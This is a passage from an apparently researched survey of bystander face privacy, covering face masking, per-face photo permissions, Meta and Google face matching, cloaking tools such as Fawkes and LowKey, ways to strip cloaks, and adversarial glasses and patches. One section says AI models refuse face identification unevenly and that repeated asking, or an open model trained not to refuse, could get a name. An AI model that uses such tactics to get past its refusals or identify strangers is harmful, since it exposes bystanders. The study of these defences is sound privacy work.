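A solid mask over the entire face passes the restoration test because it leaves nothing of the face to restore. Deleting the face and drawing a new one in the gap comes close to passing, while blur and fine pixelation fail. A solid mask is the obvious choice for pictures that go only to an AI assistant.

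A picture should be called anonymous only if it also withstands attackers who identify people by their clothes, build, walk and surroundings. No face replacement can pass this test, because all of them leave those clues in place, and even MOSAIC does not pass. Makers who hide only faces should say that the face is hidden, not that the picture is anonymous.

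## Photo-sharing services: access rules for each face and limits on matching

A photo-sharing service sends a picture separately to each person who opens it, so it could show a face to some viewers and hide it from others. On the large services, however, the person who uploads a photo chooses its audience, and that choice applies to everyone pictured.

*Face/Off* (Ilia, Polakis and colleagues, 2015) studied the consequences of Facebook's photo access rules. Facebook treated the uploader as the photo's owner, who did not need permission from the people in it and could ignore their requests to remove it. Tagging someone made the audience larger, because by default that person's friends could see the photo too.

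The researchers rebuilt part of a real friendship network, with 55,109 people around four connected users. One of the four, whom they call Bob, lets only his 339 friends see photos of him. If another of the four uploads a group photo for "friends of friends", then 2,871, 7,465 or 47,829 people outside Bob's circle can see him, depending on the uploader. Even with every photo set to "friends only", 92% of 128 volunteers could see photos of tagged strangers posted by themselves or their friends.

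Many people would never learn that a photo of them existed. Ilia and colleagues counted 7,244 recognisable faces in 2,000 of the photos. Uploaders had tagged only 2,331 of them, so no notice went out for the other two-thirds.

### A separate permission for each face

Face/Off attaches permissions to faces instead of whole photos:

1. When someone uploads a photo, the service compares each face with the uploader's contacts, then with the contacts of anyone it has recognised. It can search more widely if it has the computing power.
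2. It notifies each recognised person, who confirms the match and chooses which lists of friends may see their face. The face stays hidden until they do.
3. It prepares a blurred, pixelated or solid patch for each face.
4. When someone opens the photo, the service looks up which faces they may see and covers the others.

If Bob has blocked Alice, the service leaves photos showing his face out of his album when she browses it, because a covered face there would obviously be his. She may still find such a photo, with his face covered, in the album of someone else in the picture.

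On a desktop computer, preparing a patch took 2.3 milliseconds and producing a viewer's version took 52 on average. Ilia and colleagues compared this with the 330 milliseconds Facebook needed to recognise the faces in a photo, and estimated that processing time would increase by at most 15.6%. But recognition happens once per photo, while the service would produce a version for every viewer. After seven views, producing the versions would have taken longer than recognising the faces. Most of the 52 milliseconds was spent loading the photo, which a service does anyway, and each extra face added only 2 milliseconds. Storage may be a bigger problem, because a photo with three restricted faces can have eight versions.

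To test the protection, the researchers showed 34 people photos in which they had blurred one friend's face. Participants named the right friend in 12.6% of 448 photos, named the wrong one in 4.6% and made no guess in the rest. They recognised two-thirds of the friends they identified from the other people in the picture. The task was easier than usual because participants knew the hidden person was a friend, but a jealous partner or a suspicious employer would try harder than a volunteer. Software can also recognise blurred faces that people cannot, so a solid patch would be safer.

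The prototype only detected faces and relied on the uploader to tag them, so the study does not show how often the full system would identify the right person. That system would probably miss most bystanders in smart-glasses photos, because they are rarely the wearer's contacts. For people without an account, Ilia and colleagues suggest either leaving the decision to the uploader or hiding all unidentified faces, which is the only one of the two options that protects strangers.

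Other designs for joint control have similar limits. Some earlier ones let the people in a photo agree on one audience, which can leave a minority exposed. *Privacy Intelligence* (2020), a survey, describes HideMe, which applies each person's viewing rules automatically so they need not decide photo by photo. It also covers systems that reward users with greater trust for considering others when they share. Such systems do little to help someone the uploader will never meet again. Sophos describes a Snapchat patent for altering faces according to each person's settings. To recognise these people, Snapchat would have to store reference images of everyone who signed up.

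### Using location to find the right people

*SnapMe if you can* (2013), by Benjamin Henne, Christian Szongott and Matthew Smith, proposed warning people about photos instead of restricting who sees them. Users would mark private places on a map or report where they were. When someone uploaded a photo taken at one of those places, the service would notify the users who might be in it. It could also compare faces with profile pictures to narrow the list.

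In a "privacy-privacy-tradeoff", Henne and Smith's term, people give up some private information to protect something more private. *Awareness about photos on the Web and how privacy-privacy-tradeoffs could help* reports their survey of 414 people, who considered photos shared by strangers a greater threat than those shared by friends. For a service based on this tradeoff, 67.5% agreed to the use of their existing profile pictures, 39.6% to marking private places and 19.1% to constantly sharing their location, the option that would work best. The participants were on a university mailing list and had answered an invitation that mentioned privacy, so the general public may be less willing.

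Morris, Newman and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Know You Are Tracked by Photos That You Didn't Take*, report that the SnapMe team's system took up to an hour to check an image and in many cases detected only 50–70% of privacy violations. In their own system, LAMP, members mark places as sensitive, such as any pub in the evening or one particular gym. LAMP compares the faces in a new photo only with those of members who have marked the place where it was taken, and replaces any that match. If a member has marked the place as highly sensitive, a weaker match is enough.

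LAMP took 128 milliseconds to find the relevant rules among a billion and less than 100 milliseconds to compare 18 faces with 5,000 candidates, but replacing each face took about 8 seconds.

Morris and colleagues did not measure how often the matches were right, which could be a serious problem. They used recognition software with a reported accuracy of 99.38%. If that means 0.62% of different-person comparisons produce a false match, the 90,000 comparisons for the 18-face photo would produce about 560 false matches, or 31 per face, and LAMP would replace nearly every face in the photo. At a false match rate of one in a million, the same comparisons would produce 0.09 false matches. Even at that rate, comparing the photo's faces with all 2.4 billion Facebook users would produce about 43,000 false matches, so narrowing the search matters for accuracy as well as speed.

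A false match in LAMP would only spoil the uploader's picture, but one in a warning service or in SITARA's consent requests might show a stranger's photo to the wrong person.

To test the replacements, Morris and colleagues asked 102 people to find a man and a woman in group photos, using a reference picture of each. The table shows the share who failed:

| The person's face in the photo | Man | Woman |
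|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 30% | 26% |
| Blurred | 79% | 68% |
| Replaced | 84% | 77% |

The evidence that replacement works better than blurring is weak, because the difference was only five to nine people, with one photo of each kind per person. Participants also had trouble spotting the change. Only 32% thought the photo with a replaced face had been altered, while 45% thought an untouched photo had been. In the prototype, someone chose the replacement face by hand, and in the example it belonged to another person in the picture. A service that routinely replaced faces would show people next to companions they had never met.

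### Facebook's tag suggestions and the matching that remains

Facebook's Face Recognition setting used to suggest tags and automatically notify people who had opted in when they appeared in photos or videos that others had posted. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. In November 2021 Jerome Pesenti, then the company's vice president of artificial intelligence, announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that Facebook would shut the system down and delete more than a billion templates (stored embeddings). He cited public concern and a lack of clear rules from regulators.

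The shutdown followed a $650 million settlement, and Facebook intended to keep DeepFace, its recognition software, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). Facebook could therefore still build another gallery after deleting the templates. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas a further $1.4 billion over its collection of biometric data, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024).

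People who had opted in lost their warnings about untagged photos. Blind users lost the names in Facebook's automatic image descriptions, which had identified people in about 4% of photos. Pesenti called those names a valuable feature and wrote that Meta would be public about how it intended to use any future face recognition. Five years later, WIRED, not Meta, revealed the NameTag code in Meta's app. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, has since said that the company is exploring several uses of face recognition, including helping visually impaired people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

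Meta now matches faces for narrower purposes. *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* lists detecting scams that misuse public figures' faces, confirming users' identities, and finding content that breaks Meta's rules on violent events or child sexual exploitation. The software may also process the faces of other people in those images, but Meta says it does not identify them and deletes their embeddings after the comparison. People without an account have no practical way to object beforehand, because they would not know that Meta was processing their faces.

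Google Photos matches faces within each user's own library. If the user turns on Face Groups, Google computes a numerical model of each face and groups similar faces, according to Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*. It may also use clothing and when the photos were taken to include pictures where the face is not visible. The names users add are private to their account. Google deletes the models if the user turns the feature off or, according to its *Face Groups retention policy*, after two years of inactivity.

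The account holder makes this choice for everyone in the library. A bystander who appears in a friend's photos has no setting of their own, whether or not they use Google. To honour an objection across all libraries, Google would have to search them for the person's face, the kind of matching that person wanted to prevent. Apple Photos also groups people by face, but does so on the user's devices. This limits what Apple receives but gives the people pictured no more say.

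Newer features also let the account holder decide whether the faces in their photos are used for other purposes. PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini can now use the faces in a library to generate new pictures, and that Google has turned this off by default in the EU, the UK and Japan. N.C. Cooperative Extension's *Is Facebook Scanning Your Camera Roll* explains that an optional Facebook feature sends photos from a phone's camera roll, including unposted ones, to Meta for AI analysis. PhoneArena notes that users who agree also allow Meta to analyse facial features. A wearer could therefore send a bystander's face to Meta without publishing anything.

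### Face search engines and AI assistants

A service's rules do not bind anyone who has already copied a photo from it. A face search engine such as PimEyes can respond to a removal request by deleting particular links or by blocking the face. A deleted picture may reappear at another address. Blocking lasts longer, but the engine has to keep an embedding of the person's face and compare it with new pictures or search results. Blocking will also miss some pictures. If it caught 95% of them and its misses were independent, someone with 40 pictures online would have an 87% chance of at least one remaining searchable. The engine also has to check that the request comes from the person pictured, which may mean collecting more information about them.

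A wearer might instead upload the photo to an AI assistant and ask who it shows, but some assistants decline to answer. In *MMPB* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person from a labelled reference picture appeared in another photo. Its explanation was safety training and filters, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence.

*Face-Human-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-4V and GPT-4o, accessed through Microsoft's Azure service, did much worse on questions about age and facial expression, partly because they refused to answer. A low score on a face benchmark can reflect refusals rather than inability. One reply gave the reason that the face was blurred, which suggests that Azure may have obscured it before the model received the image. Obscuring the face would be more reliable than a refusal, because rewording the question cannot get a model to identify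 a face it has not received.

*MultiPriv* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that included re-identification, and used an AI evaluator to decide whether each reply was a refusal. It counts a confident wrong name as an attempted answer rather than a refusal, which is sensible because a wrong name can also harm someone.

Refusals can also be inconsistent. For *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers sent each request to alter a picture of a face five times under identical conditions, and GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Its refusal rate also depended on whether the request described the person as gay or straight. These were requests for edits, not names, but if refusals to name people vary in the same way, a user might get a name by asking again. An assistant that independently refused 90% of the time would have a 41% chance of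 complying at least once in five attempts.

A model's refusal may stop a careless wearer who asks out of curiosity, but a hostile one can use a face search engine or an open model that someone has trained not to refuse.

### Why warnings require matching

A service can warn people about photos of themselves only if it can recognise them. It has to store an embedding for everyone who wants warnings and compute one for each uploaded face that might be theirs, including the faces of people who never joined. When Ilia and colleagues wrote, Facebook users were uploading more than 350 million photos a day. Their sample averaged 3.6 recognisable faces per photo, which would make about 1.3 billion faces a day.

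The service could delete the embeddings of people who do not match, as Meta says it does now. This is much better than keeping them, but outsiders cannot easily verify the deletion, and the service still keeps a gallery of people who asked for warnings. The company could use the same software to list every photo of one of those people, for its own purposes or under a court order. Searching by location reduces the number of faces to compare, but the company learns which clinics or bars its members want to keep private. Encrypted matching, as in I-Pic, could hide the embeddings from the service if the agents involved did not collude.

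A warning also usually comes after publication, when others may have copied the photo. If the uploader has hidden the post from the person pictured, the warning reveals it to them, which could endanger the uploader if that person is an abusive former partner.

A service needs much less information to hide a face than to warn the person it belongs to. It could cover every face it detects in a new photo until the uploader tags that face and the tagged person agrees to be visible. This needs face detection but no recognition, and it would protect strangers and people without accounts by default. An uploader could cheat by tagging a stranger's face with the name of an accomplice, who would then approve the photo, but an uploader who was only careless would not do this.

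The main drawback is inconvenience. Uploaders in the Face/Off study tagged about a third of recognisable faces, so most faces would stay covered unless people tagged far more. A service could cover only the faces that a classifier labels as bystanders, but this would expose anyone the wearer deliberately filmed.

For strangers recorded by smart glasses, covering faces by default is better than warning them, since few would have registered for warnings with the wearer's service. Warnings make more sense as an option for people with a particular reason to want them. Someone whom a stalker keeps photographing, for example, may reasonably decide that the protection is worth giving the company their face data.

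## Altering photos so that recognition models fail

Cloaking changes a photo just enough to mislead recognition models. It is meant to hide a face from face search engines but not from the person's friends, whereas covering the face hides it from both. Anyone can cloak a picture before posting it, without the cooperation of the photo service or the search engine.

### How software computes a cloak

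Let *x* be the original photo and *δ* the change to its pixels. Cloaking software looks for the change that moves the embedding as far as possible without becoming too visible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(\delta) \le \rho$$

Here *f* is the recognition model, *f*(*x*) is the embedding of the original photo, and *D* is the distance between two embeddings. *v* measures how visible the change is, and *ρ* is the highest value of *v* the user will accept. The simplest choice for *v* is the largest change to any colour value. If *ρ* is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

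The software works out whether to raise or lower each colour value to push the embedding further away, adjusts each value slightly, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. A face of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 colour values. Changing one of them by 8 barely moves the embedding, but the software chooses all the changes so that their effects add up. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

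The user rarely knows which recognition model a collector runs, so the software computes the cloak on public models and relies on transfer, the tendency of a change that misleads one model to mislead others.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning changes the photos from which someone builds a gallery or trains a model. Evasion changes the photo that someone submits for identification.

Bystanders can't cloak a photo that a smart-glasses wearer takes of them. To evade recognition in it, they would have to change how their face looks to the camera, for instance with specially patterned glasses. They can cloak the photos they post themselves, which a collector may add to a gallery. If a wearer later photographed them, the recognition model would compare an unaltered face with misleading embeddings from the cloaked photos.

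### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes, a tool from the University of Chicago, is the best-known system for poisoning galleries. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe three steps:

1. The software compares the user's photos with those of randomly chosen people in a public dataset and picks the person whose embeddings are least like the user's.
2. For each of the user's photos, it searches for a small change that moves the embedding towards a photo of that person. Aiming at a real face makes the search faster and avoids extreme embeddings that a collector could easily spot.
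3. The user posts only cloaked photos and removes their name from pictures that others have posted.

Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes on 82 photos of one member of the team. They uploaded 50 cloaked photos to each of three commercial services, then tried to identify the person in the other 32, unaltered. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition in all the test photos at Microsoft, 34% at Amazon and none at Face++, a Chinese service. The team then computed cloaks on a model trained to resist small changes, which tends to produce cloaks that work better against other models. These prevented recognition in every test photo at all three services.

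Even if none of 32 photos of one person is recognised, the true recognition rate could still be as high as about 9%. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) also objected that the gallery contained only 50 images and that Shan's team checked only the best match. Police often review a list of candidates, and a smart-glasses wearer could do the same while looking at the person.

LowKey works on embeddings directly, without assuming that the collector trains a model on each user's photos. Its objective, leaving out a scaling factor, is

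$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|f_i(x)-f_i(x')\|^2+\|f_i(x)-f_i(G(x'))\|^2\Big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

The altered photo is *x′*, and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are several recognition models (four in the released version). Each model receives the face after detection and alignment. *G* is a slight blur, so the cloak has to work on a blurred copy too. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to people, and *α* sets how heavily the software penalises visible changes. These changes have no fixed limit, so some photos change more than others.

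Cherepanova and colleagues used a public collection of photos of 530 celebrities and protected 100 of them. For the Amazon test they also added a large set of photos of other people. The table shows how often each service recognised a protected person in an unaltered photo:

| Service | Gallery photos unaltered | Gallery photos cloaked with Fawkes | Gallery photos cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
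| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did much worse in this test than in its developers' test, even at its strongest setting. With a list of 50 candidates, it made almost no difference.

LowKey was weaker on full-size photos in a smaller test with ten people. Amazon's system listed the right person among its top 50 matches for 32.5% of pictures, compared with 98.5% without protection. The ten people had an average of 17 gallery photos each. With five each, the figure fell to 11%. If each gallery photo has the same independent chance of leading to a match, 11% for five photos implies about 33% for 17, close to the measured 32.5%. By the same calculation, the system would find someone with 50 cloaked photos online about 69% of the time. Posting fewer photos therefore helps even people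 who cloak all of them.

The cloaks are also visible. Cherepanova and colleagues found that Fawkes could add what looked like a moustache or lines on the nose, while LowKey changed the texture of the skin and left spots. When they raised LowKey's *α* from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the changes less noticeable, Amazon's top-50 recognition rate rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. On a graphics card, LowKey took 32 seconds per photo and Fawkes took 54.

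### The retraining argument

A user has to choose a cloak before posting a photo and can't change it once someone has copied the picture, but the collector can choose a recognition model afterwards. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this order of events defeats any poisoning tool. Because the collector needs only one model that the cloak doesn't fool, a photo posted today has to mislead every model built while the person's face stays recognisable, which can be ten years or more.

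Carlini (2022), a member of the same team, expresses this in a talk as the order of two logical symbols. For evasion, the requirement is

$$\forall f\;\exists\,\delta:\; \delta \text{ misleads } f$$

This means that for every model there is some change that misleads it, which is usually true. Poisoning needs the much stronger

$$\exists\,\delta\;\forall f:\; \delta \text{ misleads } f$$

so that one fixed change misleads every model, including those that don't exist yet.

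A collector can exploit the order of events in two ways, one of which is to wait for better models and run them on photos already collected. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with older and newer recognition models on the same celebrity photos that Cherepanova's team used. For each of 20 randomly chosen people, they cloaked every photo in the gallery and measured how often the system misidentified an unaltered photo. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for the model used to compute its cloaks.

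Version 1.0 of Fawkes, from April 2021, used newer models and chose among them at random (Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023)). It misled one standard recogniser every time and also worked against several others, but failed against MagFace, published a month before the update. LowKey misled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built by adapting CLIP, a general-purpose image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. That recogniser got 16% of LowKey users' photos wrong, compared with about 8% of unprotected people's photos.

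The other way is to train a model on cloaked photos. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a collector can run them on any labelled set of faces. Radiya-Dixit's team cloaked photos of up to 265 celebrities with each tool and trained a recogniser to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. Before this training, the recogniser misidentified people who used the tools 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards, it misidentified users of the tools no more often than anyone else. The team also trained a detector that identified photos altered by either tool with 99.8% accuracy. A collector could use it to discard cloaked photos and keep any clean ones, and the police could use it to single out people who try to hide.

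Switching to a better cloak doesn't protect photos already posted with an older one. The second version of Fawkes always misled a model when it was the only version used, but misled it only 6% of the time when half of a person's photos carried the first version. A single uncloaked photo in the gallery also greatly weakened protection, and most adults already have some online. A collector could use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out.

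Robust models can be less accurate on unaltered photos, which might discourage a collector from using them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues addressed this by running the most accurate model first and the robust one only when the best match was weak. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos needed both models.

The test favoured the collector in some respects, since the photos were clear and already aligned. A collector who waits for a new model must also keep the photos or be able to download them again, because the new model can't use an old model's embeddings. A face search engine that shows its users the matching pictures can probably meet this requirement.

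### Replies to the argument

Fawkes's developers conceded in 2020 that the tool was not future-proof. Ben Zhao, one of them, told UChicago CS, his department's news site, that he expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would have a lasting role. In early 2021 the team reported signs that Microsoft had trained its service against Fawkes, and the team released a fix, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). The fix could protect only photos that users had not yet posted. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022, and it was still available in early 2026.

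Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reply more directly in *Protego*. They accept that training a model on protected photos may weaken the protection, but say that this requires labelling the photos by hand, which is impractical for a large search engine. But the 2021 attack didn't require labelling cloaked photos found on the web, because the collector could cloak a set of labelled celebrity photos themselves. Protego's code is also public, so a collector could do the same with it, and one who simply waits needs no labels.

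Radiya-Dixit's team considered a better defence, in which each user's cloak depends on a secret random choice, so that training a model on one person's cloaks would not help it overcome another's. Nobody had built such a tool at the time, and it would still fail against someone who collects the photos and waits for better recognition models.

### Make-up, diffusion models and reusable masks

Newer tools try to make cloaks faster to apply and less conspicuous. Some add make-up to the face in the photo, which people may accept more readily than odd textures. Early versions used GANs, and later ones use diffusion models. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) lets the user describe the make-up in words. DiffAIM, from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), steers a diffusion model towards another person's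 identity as it generates the picture, without adding make-up. *AuraMask* (2026) is a way to develop cloaks that look like decorative photo filters.

Other tools compute one mask per person, which the user adds to every photo. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, which needs only one picture of the user. A generative model uses that picture's embedding to make eight synthetic pictures of the person with different poses, expressions and lighting. The software then looks for a single mask that moves all eight away from the most similar face in a reference set and towards the least similar one. It allows larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth and in areas of fine detail, where people are less likely to notice them.

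Yahn and colleagues compared FaceCloak with 18 other methods, using published figures for the rivals. The table shows how often a recogniser took the altered face for a different person:

| Method | Type of change | Average of four recognisers | FaceNet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN (2022) | Make-up | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| CLIP2Protect (2023) | Make-up from a text prompt | 61.2% | 42.6% |
| DiffAM (2024) | Make-up from a diffusion model | 75.6% | 63.0% |
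| Adv-Diffusion (2024) | Other changes from a diffusion model | 60.1% | 35.0% |
| Adv-CPG (2025) | A newly generated portrait | 79.3% | 63.5% |
| FaceCloak (2026) | Pixel noise | 82.9% | 65.5% |

Methods have improved much since 2022, but the best one still failed on about a third of photos against FaceNet, a recogniser from 2015. *Flux-Guard* (2026) notes that make-up methods still transfer poorly to unfamiliar models and that some styles still look conspicuous.

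In a separate identification test with 500 people, FaceCloak's reusable masks protected 85–88% of photos on average, compared with about 81% on a set of celebrities. In both tests, the cloaked photo was submitted for identification against a gallery that contained clean photos of the same person. The results therefore measure evasion rather than poisoning, which is the protection bystanders need.

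Protego's test is closer to that problem. Protego learns a flat mask from several photos of the user, then bends it to fit the angle and expression of the face in each new photo. This takes 93 milliseconds per photo on a high-end graphics card and avoids the ghostly second face that can appear in video when a mask stays flat. Wang and colleagues searched for a person with *K* photos in the gallery and measured what share of the top *K* results showed that person. The average was 71.7% without protection and 1.1% or less when only the gallery photos or only the search photos carried the mask.

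Wang and colleagues call that case easy but unrealistic, because a searcher might start from a cloaked profile picture. With smart glasses it is the normal case, since the wearer's photo is clean. But every photo in the gallery still has to be cloaked. If the wearer searches with a cloaked picture, reusable masks can make people easier to find, because they may give all of a person's photos similar embeddings. One version of Protego raised the result to 78.5%, higher than with no protection. The final version trains the mask to spread the embeddings of a person's photos apart, which brought the result down to 18.1%. Against MagFace, a stronger recogniser, the result was still 34%.

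These results are limited evidence of how well cloaks work against the recognisers a collector might use now. MagFace and the newest of Yahn's ten models date from 2021, and the newest model in Wang's tests dates from 2022. If cloaks lose their effect as models improve, researchers should test each cloak on models that came out after it.

### Compression and purification

Cloaks have lost little protection under simple processing such as the compression photo services apply on upload, even though compression could erase small changes. Saving LowKey's photos as JPEGs raised Amazon's top-50 recognition only from 2.4% to 3.8%. Blurring Fawkes's photos lowered the collector's accuracy on other people by up to 18%, while protection stayed above 98%. Protego's results barely changed after JPEG compression, resizing and two kinds of smoothing filter. Yahn and colleagues report that FaceCloak also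 holds up under compression and blurring, though how well depends on the recogniser.

Purification is a more targeted attempt to remove the cloak before computing the embedding. *FaceGuard* (2020) trains a network *P* to estimate the change and subtract it:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x' - P(x')$$

A diffusion model can also remove a cloak without having been trained on cloaked photos. It adds enough random noise to drown out the cloak, then removes the noise step by step, and most of the cloak disappears with it. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) explains that the model removes the cloak because it treats it as noise. Too little added noise leaves part of the cloak, while too much also removes details that identify the person.

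Some methods of removing cloaks take less computation. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) shrinks or compresses the picture, then restores the detail with a network that enlarges images, treating different regions of the face separately. It targets cloaks designed to stop AI tools from editing portraits, so it may not work as well on cloaks designed to block face recognition.

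*AEGIS* (2025), which cloaks three-dimensional avatars instead of photos, suggests that less visible cloaks are easier to remove. After a range of attempts to remove the strong version, a recogniser matched 0.44% of the avatars on average. For a subtler version, the average was 4.83%, and the match rate reached 15% after a combination of noise removal, face restoration and compression.

Neither Wang's team nor Yahn's tested its cloaks against diffusion purification or against a recogniser trained on photos cloaked the same way. A serious collector would try both attacks.

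### Why cloaking rarely helps a bystander

A bystander who can't alter the wearer's photo depends on the gallery containing no uncloaked, named picture of them. Cloaking their own posts helps only if there are no uncloaked photos of them online, and other people have usually posted some. In Shan's tests, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photos in the collection were uncloaked.

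Shan and colleagues suggested a workaround in which the user opens a second account under another name and fills it with pictures of someone else, cloaked so that their embeddings resemble the user's real face. A model trained on both accounts may then give the wrong name. This kept protection above 87% with up to 31% of the photos uncloaked, but only if the user knew which model the collector ran. It is also a lot of work for a bystander.

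The uploader is better placed to cloak a bystander. LowKey needs only the photo, not the person's name or other pictures of them, so a photo service could apply it to every face when someone posts a picture. Reusable masks suit strangers less well. Protego needs several photos of the person, and FaceCloak would have to compute the stranger's embedding and generate synthetic pictures of them, which seems at odds with protecting their privacy.

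Glasses could also cloak faces before saving them, but the processing is slow. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would take LowKey 2 hours and 40 minutes on the graphics card its developers used. Protego would need about 28 seconds per face on a much faster card.

A service or device that would cloak strangers' faces could cover them instead. Covering takes less computation, and a solid mask still hides the face when recognition models improve. Cloaking makes more sense for people the uploader wants to show, such as friends in a group photo who are happy to be seen but don't want to appear in a face search engine. Even then, the uploader should assume that the protection will eventually stop working.

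## What a bystander can wear or carry

Special glasses, face paint and patches change how a face looks to recognition software, and phone apps warn that smart glasses may be near. None of these depends on the camera's cooperation, unlike the LED and radio tags, which signal a camera to protect the wearer.

### Hiding from face detectors

Early face-hiding glasses and make-up targeted the Viola–Jones detector, published in 2001 and for years the standard way to find faces. It slides a window across a greyscale picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. One early check is whether the eyes are darker than the cheeks below them. In simplified form, a window passes only if

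$$C - E \ge t$$

where *C* is the average brightness of the cheeks, *E* that of the eye region and *t* a threshold. With cheeks at 140 and eyes at 80, the difference is 60. The detector discards a window as soon as it fails an early stage, so upsetting a few contrasts can hide the whole face.

The Privacy Visor, which Isao Echizen and colleagues in Japan presented in 2013, is a pair of glasses with near-infrared LEDs that light up the area around the eyes and nose with light people nearby can't see. If the light raises *E* from 80 to 150, the difference becomes −10 and the window fails. A later version replaced the LEDs with a material that reflects ordinary light, so it needed no battery. FacePET, from Alfredo Perez and colleagues, uses visible LEDs on goggles, which a bystander can switch off to allow a photo. CV Dazzle, a design project by Adam Harvey, uses make-up and hair to break up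 the expected pattern of light and dark.

For *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016), Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie uploaded photos of the Privacy Visor and CV Dazzle to Facebook. Its detector found the face in the examples they chose but missed some others, and they gave no detection rate. They also drew bars over the eyes in 100 celebrity photos. Facebook still found about 21% of faces behind the thickest black bars but only 2% behind white ones, perhaps because a white bar removes the dark shadows around the eyes.

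Everyday clothing helped less. Facebook detected 96.4% of faces with sunglasses and 94.5% of faces with hats. It detected 88% of faces with scarves in one photo collection and 57% in another, where the scarves usually covered the nose and people more often had their eyes closed.

Neural detectors are harder to mislead because they learn many cues from millions of varied pictures, including faces with glasses, beards and make-up. If one cue is missing, the others may be enough to detect the face. These detectors still miss many partly visible faces, as EgoBlur did at the edge of the picture. Covering most of the face can therefore work even when painting a few shapes on it doesn't.

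Hiding from detectors can also prevent redaction. If face paint defeated the detector that Google's glasses use to redact faces, the bystander's face would reach Gemini uncovered, and people could still recognise it.

### Why infrared light often fails

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, but most colour cameras have a filter that blocks it because it would distort the colours. If a filter lets through 1% of the light, a 5-watt LED has the effect of a 0.05-watt one. Infrared glasses therefore work better against security cameras that run without the filter at night than against phones or smart glasses, and a bystander can't tell which kind of camera is pointing at them.

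*Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a cap with infrared LEDs under the peak, aimed at the face. The light stops the software from finding the facial landmarks it uses to align the face. Each LED draws 5 watts at a wavelength of 850 nanometres, and one rechargeable battery runs one LED for at least two hours. Three LEDs on that battery would last about 40 minutes. LEDs at 940 nanometres also work but appear dimmer to the camera for the same power.

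### Frames and patches that mislead recognition

A bystander can also wear a pattern that lets the software find their face but makes it compute a misleading embedding. Designing the pattern takes the same kind of optimisation as cloaking, but the changes are confined to the worn item. The pattern must still work once printed, and when the light changes or the head moves.

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern, cut it out and stuck it to an ordinary pair of glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. When team member Lujo Bauer wore a pair, the software misidentified him as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of test photos. The team took the photos indoors under controlled light and had full access to the recognition model, which a bystander would not have.

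*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) repeated the attack digitally on a model that recognised ten people. Even after the model had standard training against small image changes, a strong attack cut its accuracy to below 40%. The frames worked, but again the attacker knew the model.

Later designs dealt with some of the physical problems. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes frames whose designers included different head poses in training, varied the lighting and limited the print to a range of brightness. Other designers put the pattern on hats, stickers, fabric masks and 3D-printed masks. According to a survey by Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, patterns lose much of their effect in real photos if their designers don't model the camera's processing. Software that removes noise from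 a picture may also remove the pattern.

Some of these designs make the software identify the bystander as another real person, as the Jovovich frames did, which protects the bystander but can harm that person. A pattern that only lowers the similarity to the bystander's own photos is safer, though a search may still return whoever is the closest match.

### Tests on people in 2025 and 2026

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey patch to wear on the forehead. They designed it by repeatedly querying a recognition model, ArcFace, for similarity scores, without access to its workings. Ten people wearing the patch then walked towards a camera for a minute, indoors and outdoors, moving their heads within a 15-degree range. ArcFace misidentified them in 63–72% of frames, depending on the light and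 the photo collection they were matched against. FaceNet, which the team had not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92–99%.

Light made little difference in this test, though the test covered only a narrow range of camera angles. Position mattered a great deal. In simulations, removing the part just above the eyebrows almost eliminated the effect. A misidentification rate of 63% still leaves about 660 correct frames in a minute of video at 30 frames per second, so someone wearing smart glasses could search with many frames and look for the name that keeps coming up.

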